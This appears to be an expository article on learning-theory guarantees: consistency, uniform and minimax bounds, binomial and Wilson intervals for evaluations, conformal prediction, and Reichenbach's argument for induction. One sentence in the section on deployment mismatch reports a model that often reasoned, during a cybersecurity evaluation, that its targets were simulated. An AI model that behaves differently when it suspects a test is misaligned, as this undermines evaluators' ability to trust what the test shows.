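# Asymptotic and non-asymptotic performance limits for learned classifiers and regressors

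## What a performance limit says

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of prediction from examples. Much of it concerns the average error that a learned predictor will make on new data. Results about this error are either asymptotic or non-asymptotic. An asymptotic result describes a limit, usually as the amount of training data grows without bound. A non-asymptotic bound is an inequality that holds at a stated, finite sample size. Both kinds of result can hold for the same predictor, but a user with a thousand examples may learn a lot from the bound and nothing from the limit.

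An email spam filter is a learned classifier. It takes a message and returns one of two labels, spam or genuine, using a rule that a training program derived from messages people had already labelled. A property website's price estimator is a learned regressor. It takes a flat's floor area, age and postcode and returns a number, the estimated price, using a rule derived from past sales.

### Loss, risk and the best possible predictor

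Write X for the input, Y for the correct answer and f for the predictor. The loss ℓ(f(X), Y) is the cost of one prediction. For the filter the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct label; for the price estimator it is usually the squared difference between estimate and sale price. The training data are n pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ), and the theory treats them as draws from a probability distribution P that nobody knows. The risk of f is its expected loss on a fresh draw from P:

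$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is just the probability of error.

In most problems, even someone who knew P exactly could not bring the risk to zero. Suppose a crude spam filter only checks whether a message contains a link. Say 40% of messages contain one and 70% of those are spam, while 5% of the messages without a link are spam. The best rule flags every message with a link. It misclassifies genuine messages with links and spam without them, so its risk is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 15%. This is the Bayes risk R\*, the lowest risk that any predictor could reach with this input. A filter that flags nothing has a risk of 31%, so its excess risk (risk minus Bayes risk) is 16 percentage points. The Bayes risk depends on the input. If the filter also used the sender's address, the Bayes risk would be no higher than 15%, and probably much lower. For flat prices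 under squared loss, the best predictor is the average price of all flats that share a description, and the Bayes risk is the variance in price that remains among them.

Since P is unknown, no training program can minimise the risk directly. It chooses instead from a hypothesis class F, the set of predictors it is able to return (every filter that a given network architecture can express, for example), and the standard choice is the member with the lowest average loss on the training data,

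$$\hat f_n=\arg\min_{f\in F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(X_i),Y_i).$$

Empirical risk minimisation chooses the function with the lowest training loss. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) point out in *Deep learning*, a survey of the theory, that this loss is a biased estimate of the function's risk, because the same data were used to choose the function.

Many papers use "excess risk" to mean risk above that of the best predictor in F, rather than above the Bayes risk. A predictor can then have zero excess risk and still be bad if F contains no good predictors.

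### The order of the quantifiers

A learning method is consistent if its risk converges to the Bayes risk. Written out, for every distribution P and every tolerance ε > 0 there is a sample size N(P, ε) such that

$$\mathbb{E}\,R(\hat f_n)-R^*\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } n\ge N(P,\varepsilon).$$

A uniform non-asymptotic bound puts the same quantifiers in a different order. For every ε and δ, there is one sample size N(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution P in a stated set 𝒫 and all n ≥ N(ε, δ), the excess risk is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ (the confidence level) over the draw of the training data.

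In consistency, the required sample size may depend on the distribution, while the uniform bound requires a single sample size that works for every distribution in 𝒫. If 𝒫 contains all distributions, the bound is distribution-free. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defines this term to mean that the sufficient sample size does not depend on the true distribution. In general, such a guarantee is available only relative to the best predictor in a limited hypothesis class, not relative to the Bayes risk.

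Consistency also has a weaker form, for one particular P. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) dismisses this as of little use, on the ground that the user does not know P, and asks for universal consistency, which holds for every P. But universality does not touch the sample size. Two invented learning curves make the point:

$$R_A(n)=0.05+\frac{0.45}{1+n/50},\qquad R_B(n)=0.05+\frac{0.45}{1+n/1{,}000{,}000}.$$

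Both begin at 50%, no better than a coin, and both tend to a Bayes risk of 5%.

| Sample size n | Error, curve A | Error, curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 5.2% | 49.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| 100,000,000 | 5.0% | 5.4% |

Consistency is true of both curves, so a user with n = 1,000 cannot use it to determine which one applies. The rate does not help either, because both excess risks shrink in proportion to 1/n. One can alter any consistent method so that it ignores the data and flips a coin when it has fewer than a million examples, and it will still be consistent, because a limit does not depend on any finite part of the curve.

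That alteration is artificial, but a less contrived method behaves in much the same way. A filter could store every training message and give a new message the majority label among its stored copies, or "genuine" if it has none. The set of possible emails is countable, so under any distribution some finite list of messages carries nearly all the probability. With enough data, every message on the list appears many times and its majority label converges to the best one. The filter is therefore consistent for every P, but on a realistic sample, where hardly any message recurs word for word, it lets nearly all the spam through.

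Uniform convergence allows a user to fix the sample size n in advance. *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (2018) makes this point for methods that infer causes from observational data, which cannot converge uniformly under the weakest of the usual assumptions. It proposes a local kind of uniformity instead, in which the probability of error stays low under small changes to the distribution.

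A uniform bound must cover the worst distribution at each sample size, so it can fall more slowly than the expected error on any single distribution. Suppose a class contains two predictors, g and h, that disagree on a fraction p of inputs, and g is always right. A learner that keeps h until it sees an example h gets wrong still has h after n examples with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so its expected error is p(1−p)ⁿ. For any fixed p this falls exponentially, and with p = 0.01 and n = 1,000 it is about 0.0000004. But the value of p that gives the largest expected error is 1/(n+1), which changes with n. The expected error there is roughly 1/(en), or 0.00037 at n = 1,000, so the worst-case curve falls only like 1/n.

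In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) use this effect to argue against worst-case theory. They argue that a uniform bound describes only the upper envelope of the learning curves, whereas in practice the data source stays fixed while the user collects more data. They study rates that hold for each P separately, with constants that may depend on P. The criticism seems right as a description of practice, but it does not help someone who must choose a sample size in advance, because they know neither P nor the constants. For some classes, convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so no rate can be given.

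### Upper bounds, lower bounds and minimax risk

An upper bound is a ceiling on the error of some method. A lower bound is a floor beneath the error of every method. The two meet in the minimax risk, the smallest worst-case excess risk that any method can achieve over a set of distributions 𝒫 at sample size n:

$$M_n(\mathcal P)=\inf_{A}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}\,R_P(A(S_n))-R_P^*\Big).$$

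Here Sₙ is the training sample and A is a learning method, which turns a sample into a predictor. For each method, the formula takes the largest average excess risk over the distributions in 𝒫. Mₙ is the smallest of these worst-case values over all methods. Analysing one good method is enough to bound Mₙ from above. A proof of a lower bound has to cover every method, and typically does so by using distributions that are indistinguishable given only n examples.

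Upper and lower bounds on worst-case error sometimes match up to a constant factor. Let d be the VC dimension of a class of classifiers, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and let n be the number of training examples. Bartlett and colleagues report that, for any distribution, empirical risk minimisation has an error within order √(d/n) of the best in the class. They also report that every method that returns a member of the class has an excess error of the same order on some distribution.

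People often read too much into lower bounds. A minimax lower bound means that for every method there is a distribution on which the error is at least that large, and this distribution may be different at each n. A user's measured error can be far below the bound without contradicting it, because their distribution is not among the hard ones. People also misread upper bounds as estimates of the true error, but an upper bound of 40% is compatible with a true error of 2%.

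### Which quantity goes to its limit

Sample size is only one of the things that can grow. Balakrishnan (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, contrasts classical asymptotics, in which the number of variables d stays fixed while n increases, with a high-dimensional version in which d and n increase together and their ratio stays fixed. The lecture's first example shows how much this matters. Two equally common classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, with centres a distance γ apart in units of the standard deviation. The classifier estimates each centre by the mean of n training points from that class and assigns a new point to the nearer one. If d is fixed, its error tends to the Bayes risk Φ(−γ/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If d/n tends to α, the error tends instead to

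$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2\sqrt{\gamma^2+2\alpha}}\right).$$

The extra 2α is the squared error in the two estimated centres, which no longer vanishes because the number of coordinates to estimate keeps growing. With γ = 2, the fixed-dimension limit is 15.9%, while the limit with d/n fixed is 20.7% when there are as many variables as examples per class (α = 1). Both theorems are correct, but only the one with d/n fixed resembles the situation of a user with 500 variables and 500 examples of each class.

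Other results take the width of a network to infinity. If n is held fixed, such a result doesn't show how more data would affect performance. Theorists accept these drawbacks because limits are often exact where finite-sample inequalities give only an upper bound. Balakrishnan compares the central limit theorem, which gives the full limiting distribution of a fluctuation, with the tail bounds that concentration inequalities provide.

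### On average, with high probability, or for one distribution

Expected risk is an average over all possible training sets. Suppose a method has no excess risk on 99% of training sets and an excess of 50 points on the remaining 1%. Its average excess is only half a point. But an organisation that trains once draws just one training set, and a guarantee at 99.5% confidence would have to allow for the full 50 points.

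This gap occurs in real methods. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, consider a list of M candidate regressors and seek a predictor whose squared loss is close to that of the best candidate. The optimal bound on the excess loss is of order log(M)/n on average and log(M/δ)/n at confidence 1−δ. Exponential weighting, which averages the candidates with weights that fall exponentially in their training loss, attains the optimal average bound but not the optimal high-probability bound.

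Their comparison also covers guarantees for one distribution at a time, which rank the methods differently from worst-case guarantees. For any fixed P, empirical risk minimisation over the list has zero excess risk except with probability at most Ce^(−cn), and no method can improve on an exponential rate. But in the worst case over P, the expected excess risk of empirical risk minimisation is at least of order √(log(M)/n), far above the optimal log(M)/n. For finite lists, Høgsgaard and colleagues proved that Q-aggregation, a way of averaging the candidates, is optimal by both standards. For countably infinite lists, they proved that a trade-off between the two standards is unavoidable.

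### Bounds with an unknown constant

Many published results have the form "excess risk ≤ C·n^(−a) for all n", where the exponent a is given but the constant C is not. Such a bound is formally non-asymptotic because it holds at every finite sample size, but no numerical limit can be calculated from it without C. For example, when a = 1/2 and n = 1,000, the excess risk is at most 3.2 percentage points if C is 1, but a C of 30 raises the limit to 95 points, which makes the bound useless.

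Curves A and B above both satisfy a bound of the form C/n, with C = 22.5 for A and C = 450,000 for B. If C is unknown because it depends on P, as in the universal rates of Bousquet and colleagues, nobody can compute it without knowing P. If C is the same for every distribution in 𝒫 and is unknown only because the proof doesn't evaluate it, a reader could in principle extract a value from the proof, but it might be too large to be useful.

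Theory for deep networks supplies a current example. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, proved what they describe as nonasymptotic bounds for networks built from rectified linear units, and Tang (2025), in *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, sharpened the rate for fully connected ones. For a target function of d variables with β bounded derivatives, write r for the ratio 2β/(2β+d). Tang's bound on the mean squared distance between network and target is then

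$$C\left(\frac{(\log n)^4}{n^{r}}+\frac{\log(\log n)}{n}\right),$$

with very high probability, "for n large enough". Tang gives a value neither for C nor for how large is enough. Putting numbers in is instructive all the same. With β = 2, d = 10 and n = 1,000, the bracket comes to about 316. If outcomes lie between −1 and 1 and the network's outputs between −2 and 2, the squared distance cannot exceed 9 in any case, so at this sample size the bound is informative only if C is below about 0.03. (Tang remarks that the logarithmic factor could probably be smaller.)

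Even when a bound is far above the actual error, its exponent shows how fast the bound shrinks as the sample size n grows. If the bound is proportional to n^(−1/2), quadrupling n halves the bound but doesn't necessarily halve the error.

### The i.i.d. assumption

Nearly all of this theory assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example, including those the predictor will run on in the future, is drawn independently from P. Bartlett and colleagues assume nothing else about the data, not even that the output is a function of the input. *Foundations of Supervised Learning*, a textbook chapter, describes i.i.d. sampling as a theoretical simplification and adds that many algorithms give useful results without it. When the assumption fails, the theorem no longer applies, but the predictor may still work.

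Violations of the independence assumption are easy to miss. If a set of 1,000 training messages consists of 100 originals in ten copies each, the effective sample size is 100, and an error margin that scales as 1/√n should be about three times wider than the formula gives with n = 1,000.

Violations of the "identically distributed" assumption are easier to measure. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only the requests they can classify with confidence, and certifies their precision, the share of answers that are correct. In the evaluation pool from CLINC, a collection of user requests, 6.25% of requests were out of scope. When that share rose to 30%, the precision of an unchanged policy fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to match the new proportions restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. A change in how inputs relate to correct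 answers is worse, because reweighting by input cannot help if the distribution of inputs stays the same.

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, worked out what can still be learned without the i.i.d. assumption, when noiselessly labelled data come from an arbitrary random process. Some rules that are consistent for i.i.d. data fail on other processes where a different rule would succeed. No rule that stays fixed after training succeeds on every process where success is possible, although a rule that keeps adjusting to new, unlabelled inputs can. There is also no consistent statistical test for whether a given process permits universally consistent learning, so on Hanneke's account this has to be assumed.

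### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

When a trained network does have excess risk, the excess has several sources, and most theorems control only some of them. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split it into three. Let f_F be the predictor with the lowest risk in the class F, f̂ the empirical risk minimiser, and f̃ the network that training actually returned. Then

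$$R(\tilde f)-R^*=\underbrace{R(f_F)-R^*}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\tilde f)-R(\hat f)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Suppose the Bayes risk of a filtering task is 5%, the best network of a given architecture has a risk of 6%, the one with the lowest training loss has 9%, and the one produced by a finite training run has 9.5%. The approximation error is then 1 percentage point, the estimation error 3 points and the optimisation error half a point. More data with the same architecture can remove the estimation error but not the approximation error, so a consistent method has to let its class of networks grow with the sample size n. A wider network lowers the approximation error but, in the classical account, raises the estimation error.

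The optimisation error depends on computing time, and removing it is not always worthwhile. Bottou and Bousquet showed that when computing time is the main constraint, a rough optimiser can reach a lower risk than a precise one because it processes more examples in the time available. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each example, is among the best methods for reducing the risk even though it is among the worst for minimising the training loss. The optimisation error can also be negative, since a run that stops early may return a network with a higher training loss but a lower risk than f̂.

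The split between estimation and optimisation error is less clear for large networks. Bottou and Bousquet assume, for simplicity, that f̂ is unique. A network with many more parameters than examples usually has many parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly but have different risks, so the split depends on which setting counts as f̂. Such networks are also hard to reconcile with the classical trade-off, because they can fit noisy labels almost perfectly and still predict well, as Bartlett and colleagues describe.

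## Guarantees from held-out data

Guarantees are easiest to give for a predictor that is already trained. Suppose the owner of a trained spam filter runs it on n fresh messages with known labels. If the messages are i.i.d. draws from P, the filter misclassifies each one independently with probability p, its risk under the 0-1 loss. The number of errors K then has a binomial distribution with parameters n and p. This is true regardless of how the filter works, so a deep network with a billion parameters gets the same guarantee as a rule with one threshold. Bounds computed from the training data, which a later section covers, are much harder to obtain.

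### Three 95% statements about one error rate

Write p̂ = K/n for the measured error rate, and set δ = 0.05 for a confidence level of 95%.

The central limit theorem gives an asymptotic statement. As n grows, the distribution of √n(p̂−p) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance p(1−p). Nobody knows p, so the usual recipe puts p̂ in its place in the variance, which does not change the limit:

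$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. Its coverage, the probability that it contains p, tends to 95% as n grows, for every fixed p strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem does not give the coverage at any particular n.

Hoeffding's inequality is non-asymptotic. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the filter gets message i wrong and 0 otherwise. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative variable reaches a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Together with the independence of the tests, it gives, for any s > 0,

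$$P(p-\hat p\ge t)\;\le\;e^{-snt}\prod_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,e^{s(p-Z_i)}\;\le\;e^{-snt+ns^2/8}.$$

The second step holds because a variable confined to an interval of length 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, which limits each factor in the product to e^(s²/8). The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1−δ:

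$$p\;\le\;\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The exact binomial bound, due to Clopper and Pearson, is also non-asymptotic, but it uses the binomial distribution itself. Its upper limit u is the error rate at which K errors or fewer would have a probability of exactly δ:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{K}\binom nj u^j(1-u)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

To see why this works, suppose the true rate is p. The limit u falls below p only if K is so small that a filter with error rate p would make that few errors, or fewer, with probability less than δ. All such values of K together have a probability below δ, so the bound fails with probability less than δ, at every n and for every p. (Software finds u as the 1−δ quantile of a Beta(K+1, n−K) distribution.)

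The table below gives the one-sided upper limits at 95% confidence for 200 tests. The central limit column uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the limits are one-sided.

| Errors in 200 tests | Central limit | Exact binomial | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 55.8% | 56.0% | 58.7% |

Hoeffding's bound adds the same 8.7 points in every row because it allows for the largest possible variance, 1/4. That variance is about right for a filter that is wrong half the time but much too large for one that is rarely wrong. However, the bound applies to any loss between 0 and 1, including partial credit, while the exact binomial bound requires each outcome to be either right or wrong.

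### Two hundred tests without an error

When K = 0, the central limit interval has zero width, but 200 tests without an error don't prove that the filter never errs. The exact bound u solves (1−u)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives u ≈ 1.5%.

A filter that makes mistakes is still quite likely to make none on a test set. If the true error rate p is 0.5%, the chance of no errors in 200 tests is 37%, and the central limit interval then excludes p, so its actual coverage is about 63%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since coverage at p = 0.5% does tend to 95% as n grows. But, as with consistency, the convergence holds for each fixed p and not uniformly over p. At every n, some error rates are small enough to bring the coverage close to zero. With p = 1/(100n), for example, about 99% of test sets contain no errors. The other two bounds hold for all p at once.

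Some common alternatives fail in the same way. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, notes that the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, gives the interval [0, 0] on a sample of zeros. The Student interval, a small-sample version of the central limit interval, also gives [0, 0]. Bounds that use the known range of the data keep a positive width.

A safety requirement may be much stricter than 1.5%. Under the exact bound, certifying an error rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes at least 29,956 error-free tests, the smallest n for which (1−0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. (Since ln 20 is about 3, the upper limit on the error rate after n error-free tests is roughly 3/n.) No other analysis of the same pass-or-fail results can reduce the number of tests required, because a filter with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass any shorter run without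 an error more than 5% of the time. Hoeffding's bound would require about 150 million tests.

A filter that meets the requirement may well fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted level, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 29,956 tests. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A single error raises the number of tests required to about 47,400.

### Error bars for language-model evaluations

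Researchers who test language models face the same choice of interval, often with far fewer than 30,000 questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) argued for error bars based on the central limit theorem, at a time when most developers put the best benchmark score in bold and reported no uncertainty. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, so the score estimates an underlying skill. If there are many questions, the theorem then gives a standard error for any score with finite variance. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes about 969 questions.

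Miller's real data also show how much independence matters. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has several questions about each passage. The naive standard error on DROP was 0.44 points, but allowing for correlation within passages raised it to 1.34 points. The benchmark's 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as a thousand independent ones.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using the central limit theorem to compute error bars on small, specialised benchmarks, though they accept that evaluations should have error bars and that the theorem works with thousands of questions. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 evaluations for each one at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and repeated this with five random seeds. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained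 the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Coverage was worse at smaller sizes. On a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, some intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval had close to the right coverage at all four sizes. The Wilson interval also starts from the normal approximation, but it computes the variance at each candidate value of p instead of at p̂, so its width stays positive when every answer is correct. After 200 tests without an error, the upper limit of its two-sided 95% interval for the error rate is 1.9%.

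The Bayesian intervals did well partly because the simulated accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian calculation assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues checked for this by drawing accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small samples, though this problem faded fairly quickly with more data. The 92.5% figure is also limited because it is an average over accuracies, and the central limit interval performs worst near 0% and 100%.

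Later simulations by Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, put more weight on those extremes. They used twelve pass rates between 2% and 98% and sample sizes up to 100. The central limit interval covered the truth 69.1% of the time with 15 questions and 91.3% with 100. Over all the simulated pass-or-fail data, the results for nominal 95% intervals were:

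| Interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any scenario | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central limit (Wald) | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18 points |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 21 points |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23 points |

On small samples from real benchmarks the central limit interval did better, with 84.9% coverage at 15 questions and 94.9% at 100.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 264 of 300 relevant texts. The central limit interval runs from 84.3% to 91.7%, and the Wilson interval runs from 83.8% to 91.2%. This half-point difference would not change anyone's decision, but the choice of formula matters a great deal when there are only 20 questions or when failures are very rare.

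Arawjo and Bowyer et al. both recommend the Wilson interval over Clopper–Pearson, which they find wider than necessary. That seems sensible for comparing models. But the Wilson interval is an approximation, and its coverage was as low as 90.8% in one of Arawjo's scenarios. Someone certifying a safety limit should probably use Clopper–Pearson and accept two extra points of width, because its guarantee holds at every error rate.

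### Prediction intervals for regressors

A house-price estimator is never exactly right, so counting its errors doesn't measure its accuracy. The central limit theorem gives an approximate confidence interval for its average squared error on fresh sales, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply because it requires a loss with a known maximum, and house prices have no upper limit. Split conformal prediction avoids this problem by putting an interval around each estimate and controlling how often the true price falls outside it.

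The method takes a finished predictor f and n fresh examples, the calibration set. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe it for regression in these steps:

1. For each calibration example, compute a score, here the absolute error Sᵢ = |Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)|.
2. Choose the permitted miss rate α and compute k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
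3. Let q̂ be the k-th smallest of the n scores.
4. For a new input x, report the interval from f(x) − q̂ to f(x) + q̂.

With n = 100 and α = 0.1, k is 91. If the 91st smallest error is £38,000, a flat estimated at £300,000 gets an interval from £262,000 to £338,000. With fewer than nine calibration examples, k exceeds n, and the only valid interval is the whole number line.

The guarantee is that a new price falls inside its interval with probability between 1−α and 1−α+1/(n+1). The proof uses only ranks, and *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short version of it. Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new flat, which the user can't compute until the flat sells. The proof needs the n+1 examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. I.i.d. examples always satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally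 likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1. It is at most q̂ exactly when its rank is at most k, so

$$P(S_{n+1}\le\hat q)=\frac{k}{n+1}=\frac{\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil}{n+1}.$$

Rounding up adds less than 1 to the numerator, which gives both limits. In the example, the probability is 91/101, or 90.1%. Ties can only raise the coverage, so the lower limit still holds when they occur, but the upper limit may not.

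The proof does not require f to be accurate. An inaccurate f has large errors on the calibration set and therefore gets wide intervals. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how the method also works for classifiers. The score can be one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, and the output is the set of all labels with scores of at most q̂.

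### How coverage varies between calibration sets

The 90.1% is an average over both calibration sets and new flats, so the coverage from any one calibration set may be higher or lower.

When the data are i.i.d. and the scores have a continuous distribution function F, coverage varies across calibration sets according to a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. For a fixed calibration set, the coverage is F(q̂), the probability that a new score is at most q̂. Applying F to each calibration score gives a uniform random number between 0 and 1, so F(q̂) is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, which has this Beta distribution. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives this proof, and *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects the result to the much older theory of tolerance intervals.

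With n = 100 calibration examples and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Nine calibration sets in ten give coverage between 84.8% and 94.5%. About 45% of all calibration sets give less than the nominal 90%, and 5.5% give less than 85%. With 1,000 calibration examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points.

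A user who wants 95% confidence that this one calibration set gives at least 90% coverage can choose a larger k. The probability that a Beta(k, 101−k) variable is below 0.9 first drops under 5% at k = 96, so the interval should use the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st. This is the exact binomial bound again, with a price outside the interval counted as an error.

Checking the coverage on later sales adds more noise. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the exact distribution of the coverage observed on a finite batch of future cases. With 100 calibration examples and a batch of 100 sales, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, so a value of 84% would not be strong evidence of a problem.

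### Coverage at each individual input

Conformal coverage is also an average over inputs, and this limitation is harder to fix. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug should lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. A patient would prefer conditional coverage, a guarantee that holds for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

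No method can give that guarantee for every distribution and still produce useful intervals. Let x be an input that has zero probability of recurring exactly, such as a flat with a precisely measured floor area, and let y be any price. Suppose we change P only in a small neighbourhood of x, with probability ε, so that every flat there sells for exactly y. The chance that any of the n examples falls in this neighbourhood is at most nε, so the change almost never affects the data. A method with guaranteed conditional coverage must include y in its interval at x with probability at least 1−α under the changed distribution, and therefore with probability at least 1−α−nε under the original one. Since ε can be arbitrarily small and y can be any price, the interval includes every price with probability at least 1−α, and its expected length is infinite. Barber and colleagues credit this result to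 earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) reviews similar impossibility results for estimating the average or median outcome at a given input.

A weaker guarantee is 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Ordinary conformal intervals with 99.5% average coverage achieve this, since even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. But those intervals may be very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can make them substantially narrower. Useful guarantees become possible when the user limits the subgroups in advance, for example to patients within some distance of a given patient, or to a short list of age bands with a separate calibration for each.

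The guarantees for individual inputs are asymptotic. If the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the input, a method can estimate it at x from nearby examples, and the coverage at x tends to 1−α as the data grow and the neighbourhood shrinks. Quantile regression, which directly predicts (say) the 5th and 95th percentiles of the price, has a similar asymptotic property. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to combine it with conformal calibration by scoring each example by how far the true price lies outside the predicted range. The combined method has the finite-sample guarantee on average and the asymptotic one at each input.

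### Reuse of the test set

All of these guarantees, asymptotic or not, assume that the predictor was chosen without looking at the test data. Suppose a team tests 100 candidate filters, each with a true error rate of 2%, on the same 200 messages. Each filter has a 1.8% chance of making no errors. If their mistakes are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one makes none. If the team picks such a filter and applies the exact bound, it will report an error rate of at most 1.5%, although the true rate is 2%.

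The standard fix is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With δ = 0.05/100, the exact limit for a filter with no errors on the held-out data rises from 1.5% to 3.7%, and it holds for all 100 filters simultaneously, however the team chooses among them.

This only works if the list of candidates is fixed before the test. Teams more often adjust a filter, look at the score and adjust it again. If they learn only whether each change helped, ten rounds of feedback can lead to any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different filters, and the upper limit on the error rate is 4.8% for a final filter that makes no errors on the test. Real feedback gives much more information than yes or no, so the number of filters that a team might have reached is usually impossible to count. Fresh test data are then the only simple remedy. Calibration sets have the same problem, because a user who tries several score functions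 and keeps the one with the shortest intervals breaks the exchangeability that the proof relies on.

### When deployment differs from the test

The i.i.d. assumption also requires future cases to come from the same distribution as the test data. Suppose a spam filter has an error rate of 1.5% on the old mix of messages, and then 5% of incoming mail becomes a new kind of spam that it always misses. Its error rate rises to 0.95 × 1.5% + 5% = 6.4%. A larger test set drawn from the old mail would only have estimated the 1.5% more precisely.

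Some theorems allow for a mismatch by weakening the guarantee. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) guarantees coverage of at least 1−α−η, where η allows for departures from exchangeability. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) weights calibration examples unequally, so a user can rely more on recent ones. Both require the user to know something about how the data change, which the user can't learn from the test set alone.

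With language models, the test itself may contribute to the mismatch between test and deployment conditions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in replays of a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated as part of the evaluation.

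## Reichenbach's argument from convergence

The guarantees from held-out data depend on the assumption that future cases will resemble the tested ones. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nobody can justify this assumption. Logic does not establish it, because a future unlike the past involves no contradiction, and citing its past success would be circular. Hans Reichenbach (1891–1953), a German-born philosopher of science, accepted both points but still thought he could justify induction with an argument about the limit of endless observation. His guarantee is purely asymptotic and uses no probability distribution or i.i.d. assumption. Most of the later dispute is about whether it has any bearing on a finite sample.

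### The straight rule

*The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an extract from Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938), compares induction to surgery on a gravely ill patient. A physician who doesn't know whether an operation will work, but does know that nothing else can, has reason enough to operate. Hume had wanted a proof that induction will succeed, but Reichenbach thought it enough to show that it will succeed if anything does. Sterkenburg (2018) describes this as a claim that induction is optimal, which is weaker than a claim that it is reliable.

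Reichenbach took the aim of induction to be finding the limit of a relative frequency. If an event has occurred m times in n observations, the straight rule estimates its long-run frequency as m/n and updates the estimate with each new observation. If m/n tends to a limit p, the definition of a limit alone implies that, for every tolerance ε, the estimate eventually stays within ε of p.

In some sequences, the share of 1s has no limit. In the sequence 1, 00, 1111, 00000000 and so on, where each block is twice as long as the last, the share swings forever between about one third and two thirds. No rule can find a limit that doesn't exist, so someone who uses the straight rule on such a sequence loses nothing by it.

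### Rival rules that also converge

Reichenbach saw that the analogy with surgery is imperfect, because the operation is the only remedy, whereas other rules besides the straight rule also converge to the limit. For any correction c(n) that tends to zero and keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, m/n + c(n) converges to the same limit whenever the straight rule converges.

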